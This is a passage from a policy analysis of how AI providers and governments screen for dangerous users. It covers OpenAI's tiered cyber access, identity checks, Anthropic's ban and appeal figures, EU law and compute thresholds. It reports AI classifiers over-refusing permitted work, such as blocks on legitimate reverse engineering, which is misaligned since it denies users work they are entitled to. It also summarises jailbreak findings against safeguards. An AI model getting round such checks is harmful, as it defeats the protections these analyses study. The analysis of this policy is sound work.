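| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved partners doing penetration testing and similar work | Most permissive, with stronger verification and monitoring |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability, which defenders use to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined and offered safer help, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit. The second asked the model to run that exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, and GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

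OpenAI said it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more willing, so an approved user mainly gets fewer refusals. The second example also shows the limit of an identity check, because the request included no evidence that the user had permission to attack that server. OpenAI relied on an earlier judgement about the account, and it acknowledged that wider access would need more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. For users with Trusted Access, the safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems.

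By November the programme was called Daybreak Access and had two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on two GPT-6 models, but only Red reduces them on Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, so a researcher with Blue gets the same safeguards on Astra as the general public. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical", one level above "High", requires Red and a separate approval, and customers must connect from a network address on an approved list.

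### Getting approved and staying approved

Individual applicants now need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves at login that the account holder is present. OpenAI had required stronger login protection since 1 June for people using its most permissive AI models, and it gave existing individual members until 1 October to get a physical key. A passkey (a cryptographic login credential) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the owner can copy it or sync it to another device. OpenAI must also be able to confirm the key's model, and it currently rejects two models by name.

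The rule makes an approved account much harder to hijack, which matters because such an account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. It does not protect against an approved person who turns out to be malicious. Legitimate members can also lose access because of it. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, a member who switches off the login protection can lose approval and have to verify again, with no guarantee of success. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

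OpenAI gives no fixed waiting time. Vaughan put Blue approval at several business days in August, but in July Vaughan (2026) had collected reports of waits lasting weeks and of false flags that interfered with verification. One user called the app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work under the GPT-5.6 classifiers. These complaints, gathered by a blogger, show that long waits happened but not how common they were.

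When an individual application fails, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. At least once, OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

It also remains unclear, even with verification, what unverified users are allowed to do. In May, OpenAI listed reverse engineering of compiled programs (working out how software works without its source code) among the tasks that Trusted Access makes easier. In October, Codex users reported warnings and bans while reverse engineering the software in their own devices, including Samsung televisions. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) summarised reporting by the news site 404 Media, in which an OpenAI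 engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that Codex users are allowed to do such work. A hobbyist who hits one of these blocks can't easily tell whether to wait for a better classifier or apply for verification.

### What verification does to the base rate

Identity verification is a second check that can add new evidence. In the earlier example, a provider has 10 million users, including 100 attackers, and its classifier detects 99% of the attackers but also flags about 50,000 harmless users. If 100,000 of the harmless users do security work and the classifier flags 20% of them, they account for 20,000 of the false flags and everyone else accounts for 30,000. The attackers ask the same kinds of questions as the security workers, so among people asking those questions there is one attacker for every 1,000 harmless users.

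Now 60,000 of the security workers verify their identity, and five attackers also pass, using stolen credentials or their own genuine documents. The verified group has one attacker for every 12,000 harmless members. Harmless people were 12 times as likely as attackers to be verified (60% against 5%), so the base rate of attackers fell by a factor of 12.

The rate of attackers among verified users is still about eight times the rate among users in general, which was one in 100,000. Verified users are safer than others who make the same requests, but a group that has asked for a more permissive hacking tool will contain a higher proportion of attackers than a random sample of people asking for recipes.

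Suppose the provider then loosens the screen for verified users, so that it flags only 2% of the harmless ones and catches only 40% of the attackers. This avoids 10,800 false flags over the period the original figures cover. It also lets more attackers through, and how many more depends on how well the verification works.

| Attackers who get verified | Harmless verified users per attacker | Extra attackers missed | False flags avoided per extra miss |
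|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 12,000 | 3 | 3,700 |
| 20 of 100 | 3,000 | 12 | 900 |
| 60 of 100 | 1,000 | 35 | 300 |

In the first row, loosening the screen is worthwhile unless a missed attacker does more harm than about 3,700 false flags. In the last row, attackers pass as often as honest applicants, so verification doesn't change the base rate. The security key is useful mainly because it keeps a programme near the top of the table. The assumption that the harm from a miss stays the same is generous, because giving verified users the provider's most permissive model makes each miss more dangerous.

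The 40,000 security workers who don't verify still face the strict screen, which wrongly flags 8,000 of them. The provider also has slightly more reason than before to suspect this group, because it now contains one attacker for every 421 harmless people (95 among 40,000). Even so, only about 1.2% of the flags in the group are correct. Across the whole service, verification cuts false flags only from 50,000 to about 39,000, because most of them fall on people who wouldn't think of applying for verification.

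A 99% detection rate for unverified attackers is probably too high as well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* describes OpenAI's own test of its February safeguards, in which outside testers found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. OpenAI judged that these should not block the release. After ten hours of work, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a single jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when it could try each one up to 200 times. If skilled attackers can get round the strict screen, they have little reason to risk an identity check, and the screen then applies mostly to honest users and clumsy attackers.

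Airports have run the same experiment for longer with trusted-traveller lanes.

### Checks on Claude, and who has trouble passing

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. They are needed because the categories Anthropic published in July left room for known, legitimate users to do high-risk dual-use work, but not prohibited work. A verified tester should presumably get help with penetration testing but not with ransomware. BioTIER's middle tier follows the same principle in biology.

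Proof of identity is less useful for screening biologists than for screening programmers. Someone who maintains a company's login system can often show that they own it. A virologist's passport doesn't show whether they work in a properly equipped laboratory or what their experiment is for, so a provider has to look at employers and projects, and the applicant has to disclose more.

Anthropic also checks some Claude users' identity through an outside vendor, using a document and a selfie. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained of trouble with these checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the cause. It could be a deliberate restriction, or the vendor may have difficulty with the documents, in which case the failed checks are false positives that Anthropic could fix.

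Some groups are likely to have trouble with any scheme of this kind:

- Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI lets a company enrol a whole team and, as of May, confirm that its own login system is secure. An individual has to meet every requirement alone, and the Red tier is set up for organisations.
- People without an accepted document can't start, however good their reasons. OpenAI also rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.
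- Blind users may have to line up a document and then their own face in a camera frame that they can't see. Spoken directions would help, but an automatic check that times out or rejects a badly framed picture can't tell a blind applicant from one who is hiding something.

These traits are weak evidence of whether a person is dangerous. In the example above, the 40,000 people who stay under the strict screen include people with these traits and people who don't want to give a video of their face to a company they have never heard of.

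### The nationality order of June 2026

An export-control order made access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend on nationality. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone from 12 June 2026 until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

A total suspension is a screen whose detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%. Its likelihood ratio is 1, the same as flagging people at random. Everyone the order would have allowed to use the models lost access for 18 days. Nationality was also a poor proxy for intent, since nearly all users of a programming tool are harmless, whether foreign or domestic.

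A verified-access programme wouldn't have solved the problem, because it holds documents only for people who applied, and most users never do. Many of the usual documents also don't prove nationality. A driving licence often shows a name, a face and an address but not citizenship, and a payment card or network address at best shows where somebody banks or connects from. Anthropic would have needed to collect passports or similar papers from all its users in advance to keep the models running. If 98% of 10 million users had managed this, 200,000 would still have lost access, and the company or its vendor would be holding the identity documents of millions of people who had done nothing to get flagged.

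## Account bans and appeals at AI companies

When a classifier flags a request, the user usually loses one answer, but a ban takes away the whole account and any work that depends on it. The banned person's main remedy is an appeal. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide totals, so Anthropic's figures are the best public evidence on how often AI companies ban people by mistake.

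### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Anthropic published the figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the latest set in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below come from its rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
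| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either jump.

Part of the longer rise may come from a change in what the figure includes. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits Claude to certain countries. The stated grounds were the same in July 2026 as in January, so this change can't explain the eightfold jump.

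Fraudulent accounts are another possible source of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access in countries the company doesn't serve. Mass sign-ups like these could produce millions of bans, although the networks whose accounts Anthropic counted had between 273 and 5,380 each.

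The share of bans that people appealed stayed at about 3.5%. It should have fallen sharply if the extra bans had mostly hit throwaway accounts, because it is easier for a reseller to open another account than to appeal. Either the new bans caught many ordinary users, or resellers now appeal too. The overturn rate could have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more generous, or because it reversed many bans from one faulty detector at once. A July change to how flagged users can clear themselves probably isn't the reason, because it came after the period ended.

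Reviewing 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would occupy about 70 people full time for the whole six months.

### Why an overturn rate is not a false positive rate

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. Working out the false positive rate from it takes three numbers that Anthropic doesn't publish: the share of wrongly banned people who appeal (a), the share of mistaken bans that reviewers reverse on appeal (r), and the number of harmless users. If reviewers never reinstate anyone who deserved the ban, then

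wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × r)

For the first half of 2026, different guesses give very different answers.

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Mistakes that reviewers reverse | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

All four rows fit the published figures and have the same overturn rate, 10.6%. If Claude had 50 million harmless users, the false positive rate over the half-year would be 0.08% in the top row and 3.4% in the bottom row.

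Nobody outside the company knows what share of wrongly banned people appeal. Someone with a paid plan and a year of saved conversations has good reason to, but someone who tried Claude twice will probably use another chatbot instead. People who don't read English well, or who don't want to discuss a private conversation with a stranger, may not appeal either. Determined abusers have less need to appeal. In one case in the September report, the operator of a banned platform returned within days and was soon using subscriptions in new names.

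Reviewers can also repeat the original mistake if they read the same conversation under the same rules as the classifier. An appeal works better when the user can supply evidence the classifier didn't have, such as a novelist's manuscript or an employer's letter. But a fraudster with a good story may also get an account back, so some of the 42,000 overturned bans may have been correct.

Someone who does homework with Claude in an unsupported country has broken a rule, so an appeal should fail, but the ban is a false positive if the aim is to stop dangerous people. If most of the 11.4 million bans were for spam, fraud or location, the overturn rate mainly measures how accurately Anthropic enforces those rules, and it is very little evidence of how well the company identifies people who would do serious harm.

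An account does not always correspond to one person. One account in the September report was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so banning it cut off all of them. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were building software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in such cases it bans every account it can link to the people involved. Criminals have also run attacks with access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the suspicious traffic appeared on the victims' accounts.

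### What a random audit would add

Anthropic could replace the guesses about a and r with a measurement by re-examining a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If auditors checked 1,000 bans and found 40 mistakes, the true share of wrongful bans would very probably be between 2.8% and 5.2%, which is precise enough to rule out the top and bottom rows of the table. At ten minutes per ban, the audit would take one person about a month.

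Auditors who know that an account was banned may defer to the earlier decision, so they should review a mix of banned and unbanned accounts without labels. They should also have had no part in the bans. Bans for dangerous misuse are probably a small minority, and a simple random sample might include only a handful, so Anthropic would have to sample each reason for a ban separately.

An audit of bans can't measure the detection rate, because that requires finding the malicious users the company missed. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 unbanned accounts will almost certainly contain none.

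OpenAI already has human raters who periodically check the output of its automated systems internally, according to its EU report for 2024. In the section on possible error, OpenAI gave no error rate for account terminations. It reported that its content classifier improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Like F1, that measure depends on the share of bad cases in the test set, and a relative improvement doesn't show how many users lose their accounts by mistake.

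### How a banned user appeals

According to Anthropic's help page, a banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form, which the Safeguards team can then investigate. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation because of unusual activity, a member can request a review from the same screen. Users who receive only a warning have to send an email. For companies that use Claude through its API, warnings depend on violations across the entire account, so one employee's or customer's behaviour can count against everybody else. Users banned under the Usage Policy can ask for a copy of their data, although Anthropic may restrict access depending on the violation.

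Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has been able to ask some Claude users for a government identity document and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A spokesperson said this applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company's reasoning was that people could appeal this way instead of having their accounts suspended outright.

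Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts a passport, a driving licence, a state or provincial identity card, or a national identity card. The document must be the physical original, undamaged and in date. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital licences, temporary paper documents, and student or employee cards. Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. Users get several attempts and can ask for help if every attempt fails.

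In an identity check, a real document and a matching face make it unlikely that the account belongs to a bot, and the document may settle whether the user is an adult. But the check is almost no use to someone whose question a classifier misread. A user who passes can still be banned. In August, Anthropic's page still listed location and age among the possible reasons, but by November it mentioned only repeated violations of the company's policies or terms.

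The people flagged lose privacy. Persona turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry, and a user whose template is stolen can't replace their face as they could a password. The Next Web noted that the template may count as biometric data under some US state laws. In Illinois, companies that collect such data without proper consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and then dropped it after users objected.

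Evidence about delays and missing explanations is thin. Anthropic's help page warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more e-mail, but it doesn't give a typical wait. PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces EU scrutiny over arbitrary account suspensions*, an AI-written summary of a Reddit post, describes a user who was gathering cases from EU customers. The complaints were about unexplained suspensions, the lack of effective human review, and disruption to businesses that rely on Claude. Despite the headline, the summary mentions no scrutiny other than that user's. It shows only that some customers feel they got no reasons.

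### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has counts of government data requests and child-safety reports (126,597 reports in the first half of 2026), but no totals for bans, appeals or overturned bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people who have lost their accounts, points out the same gap in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

OpenAI says that an automated system tracks each account's record of violations, sends warnings and can terminate the account after repeated misuse. Human agents typically judge the individual violations, and a human also reviews appeals against termination. Users can appeal by e-mail or through customer support. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company "may" tell users the reasons for a decision and "may" reassess it, but that it will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints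 process can lead to action against the user.

### Complaint handling under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter standards. Under Article 20, platforms must let users contest decisions about their own content or accounts, and let people who reported something contest the response, according to *EU Number of Appeals* by Automattic, which owns Tumblr. Users have at least six months to complain, and the company must reverse wrong decisions without undue delay and may not leave the outcome to software alone. Platforms must also give reasons for each moderation decision, as heise online's *50 million times right* explains. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under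 DSA* (2026).

It is less clear how much of this protects someone banned from a chatbot. The Article 20 duty applies to online platforms, which store what users post and make it public, whereas a conversation with Claude is private. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that the company considers within the Act. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20.

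Both companies file figures in the Act's standard templates, but the figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's cover May to December 2025, while OpenAI's cover the whole year and a different set of services. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, and if it takes two actions over one piece of content, it reports both. Its suspension count will therefore be higher than the number of people it locked out.

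The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the duties that now apply to that function as risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data, and transparency reports. They don't list complaint handling. The audits might still be useful, since an auditor with access to internal records could draw the kind of random sample described above. But the designation covers only search, and most bans probably have nothing to do with search.

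Social media companies overturn a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. Tumblr approved 42% of user appeals from the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. Anthropic's 11% could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. It could also reflect the kind of decision, because many social media cases concern a single post, which a reviewer can read in seconds, while an account ban can rest on months of activity.

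Independent bodies overturned 52% of the social media cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they have trouble reviewing account bans. The Appeals Centre, one such body, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most account suspension cases the platforms can't or won't hand over the content it needs to review the decision. An outside body for AI companies would need whole conversations, which are usually more private than social media posts.

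### Thirty-five research efforts and five case studies

The September report shows that some of these decisions are hard even with full access to the conversations. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts in biology. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic described most as "ordinary civilian science", with some having notable dual-use potential. It also gave five case studies from its wider investigations.

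| Research | Peaceful use | What worried Anthropic | What its biology classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spreads or evades immunity better | Vaccines and treatments | The work could make the virus more dangerous, and would take place at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | The work could create such a strain | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
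| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Weakening the viruses | The same knowledge could help strengthen one | Let it through |
| A collection of venom molecules, with a system for optimising them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules' targets cause paralysis | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly medical | The researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about the toxins' identity | Largely let it through |

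Anthropic banned these researchers' accounts, although it wrote that they were working scientists and that it did not assert they intended harm. It withheld their names because identifying them could put them in danger, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* added that uncertainty about their aims was part of the reason. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's stated ground for the bans was that the researchers had evaded its regional restrictions. Evasion is much easier to establish than intent, and an appeal could fail on that ground without anyone deciding whether the research was dangerous.

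The secrecy in these cases is weaker evidence of malicious intent than it looks. The researchers hid their locations, but a harmless scientist in an unsupported country would have to do the same to use Claude, so among users in those countries, hiding one's location has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Asking for vague progress reports is more suspicious, though scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

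Anthropic's serious reply is that a dangerous programme would look just like this. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. If scientists may not know what their own work is for, neither an interview nor an identity check would settle whether a programme is dangerous.

This makes precision hard to calculate even in principle. Anywhere from none to all of the five cases could count as correct flags, depending on how one classifies them. The polygraph committee could start from spies whom courts had convicted. Anthropic has no equivalent list of people who used Claude to work towards a biological weapon, so an honest audit of its biology bans would need a category for cases that nobody can decide.

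Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent its harms, and that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through trusted-user programmes. These programmes would help a virologist at a recognised institute in a supported country. Researchers like the ones in the case studies presumably couldn't join, because the regional rules would exclude them before anyone looked at their work.

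## Compute thresholds and customer checks at cloud providers

AI companies judge users by what they type and who they are, but governments have mostly looked for danger earlier, in how much computing power goes into a model and who rents that power. A compute threshold places extra duties on a developer that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. A false positive here is a company that has to write risk assessments and file reports for a model that could do little harm. Other rules require firms that sell or rent out AI chips to find out who their customers are.

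### The thresholds and who they cover

| Rule | Operations used in training | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
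| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same revenue test | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU requires providers above its threshold to test their models, reduce what it calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In California, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

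A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. Training on one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about six operations for each parameter in use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters in use at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That total was below every general threshold in the table, and DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024.

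Few companies come under these rules. The research group Epoch AI had found just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regulations in 2024 to carry out the executive order, it estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. It put the total paperwork at about 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, which is two months of one employee's time. This covers only the reporting, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities probably takes far more work.

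The thresholds are fixed while training runs keep getting larger, so the rules will cover more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could then fall outside the rules because a rival had trained a much larger model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before.

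### What a higher threshold or a revenue test misses

Suppose developers release 300 models in a year, and 17 of them could really help someone cause serious harm. Of the 220 models trained with less than 10^25 operations of training compute, two are dangerous. Of the 50 between 10^25 and 10^26, four are dangerous. Of the 30 above 10^26, 11 are dangerous. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue made ten of those 30, including three of the dangerous ones.

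| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 80 | 15 | 65 | 2 | 19% |
| Above 10^26 | 30 | 11 | 19 | 6 | 37% |
| Above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | 20 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 40% |

Moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 spares 46 harmless models and misses four additional dangerous ones, or about 12 spared for each miss. Adding the revenue test spares seven more harmless models and misses three more dangerous ones, or about two for each miss. A company's revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is, so the test barely improves precision, but it does spare the companies least able to afford the duties. With these numbers, the revenue test is as worthwhile as the higher threshold only if the duties burden a small company about five times as much as a large one. That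 is quite possible, since a compliance team that Google would hardly notice could take a large part of a start-up's budget.

California's law misses less than the last row implies, because the smaller developers still have to publish reports and report incidents.

These numbers are invented, but the precision in all three rows is far higher than a screen of individual users can reach. Dangerous models are probably much more common among the largest models than attackers are among chatbot users.

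### How well compute predicts danger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using compute as a first filter. Compute tends to increase with capability, developers know it before they train, and regulators can check it against records of chips and cloud use. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is slower and usually has to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base precautions on the results.

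Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to be a reliable basis for thresholds. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model that much smaller models outperformed within about a year. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, let it compute for longer when it answers, or use distillation to give it some of another model's ability with relatively little compute.

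DeepSeek supports Hooker's argument. DeepSeek-V3.1, which the company built on V3, had the lowest refusal rate for hazardous prompts in SecureBio's biology benchmark. A regulator looking for models with weak safeguards would want to know about it, but a threshold of 10^25 excludes it.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that the first model with a new dangerous ability has usually been among the largest of its time, and that smaller models catch up later, when researchers already know what to look for. This is a decent argument for thresholds as early warning, but a much weaker one for thresholds as a way to keep the ability from attackers, because the smaller model that catches up may be open-weight.

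The EU can partly correct such misses, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

### Arguing against the EU threshold

The Act also has a remedy for false positives. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that used a lot of compute on a model for a narrow purpose, or on a training run that turned out badly, might have a case. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

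A provider above the threshold has to prove its case, but it has advantages over a banned chatbot user. It knows exactly why the rule covers it, and it can present its arguments before the Commission reaches a decision. It can also afford lawyers and submit test results, which play no part in the threshold. It is hard to check whether this right to object corrects many mistakes. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't calculate an overturn rate.

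SB 53 has no equivalent. A developer above 10^26 operations either meets the revenue test or doesn't. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions each year. These could correct the rule for all developers, but they wouldn't give an individual company relief.

### The 2024 proposal to check cloud customers

A developer that trains a model on rented computers leaves records with the company that rents them out. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer check for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing power, storage and networks. The proposal, which Justia (2024) reproduces, drew on a 2021 executive order on malicious hacking and the 2023 order on AI. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreigners who opened or held accounts, much as banks do, and report foreign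 customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

A provider has to ask all its customers to find out which are foreign, so the burden would have fallen on Americans too. Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and the collection of personal data. They also argued that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, and that criminals would sign up with stolen or borrowed identities. If criminals did so, the check would mostly flag honest people who lacked the right papers.

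The objection that identity checks cost too much is strongest for small accounts. A $2 check would use up about 3% of a year's revenue from a customer who rents a $5-a-month server, but a negligible share of the revenue from one who spends a million dollars a month.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already suggested limiting such checks to the very few customers who rent very large amounts of advanced computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that, so reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 32,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill is nearly $140 million, and a provider that rents out that much already knows its customer. However, this narrower scheme does nothing about hackers who rent cheap servers, who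 were the main concern of the 2021 order.

The proposal had not become a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the AI order, which was the basis for the reports on model training. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still adopt the identity checks, but they seem to have stalled since.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The customer check that the US did adopt came through export controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one in a data centre in another country.

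A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

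"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Based on the computing time DeepSeek reported, that many chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about five months but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers training runs well below the size that California and New York regulate.

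The new threshold is also strict by the US government's recent standards. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, described an exception in an earlier chip rule that treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer as posing no significant security risk. That amount is more than twice the new threshold, although the exception was for buyers outside the embargoed countries and the government never enforced the earlier rule.

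The law covers chips and data centres, but in practice it screens customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. This is where the burden of proof has moved:

- A data centre with no Chinese customers has to be able to show a chip supplier who its customers are and who owns them.
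- A data centre that already served such companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".
- A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then, even if it bought its chips legally and had no part in the original export.
- Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips whoever their customers are, because the US considers the risk of diversion high there. As Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explained, companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports.

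A Brazilian university that wants these chips for medical research now needs a licence, while an American company's data centre in the same city can receive them with some monthly paperwork. The university is a false positive if the aim is to stop smuggling to China, and a Chinese hospital that rents computing power to read scans is one if the aim is to stop military use. The rule uses companies' origin as a stand-in for intent, as the June order on access to Anthropic's models did with people's nationality.

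BIS provided some relief by exempting the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because they "do not pose the same national security threat", and by deciding on licences case by case. An agency that wants fewer false positives could add more exemptions of this kind. But the same chips can run a recommendation system one month and train a model the next, so every exemption depends on somebody checking what the customer does.

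### Why sellers went further than the law

Some chip sellers have told neoclouds, firms that rent out AI computing power, that they won't supply them if any of it goes to Chinese companies (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, summarising CNBC's reporting). Nvidia's own earlier limit barred sales to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. The three limits measure different things, so they give different results in ordinary cases. The table assumes data centres outside the five countries that need a licence anyway.

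| H100 chips in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | US rule | Nvidia's earlier limit | Some sellers' condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | No licence needed | Supply | Refuse |
| 2,000 | 900 | Licence needed | Supply | Refuse |
| 500 | 300 | No licence needed | Refuse | Refuse |

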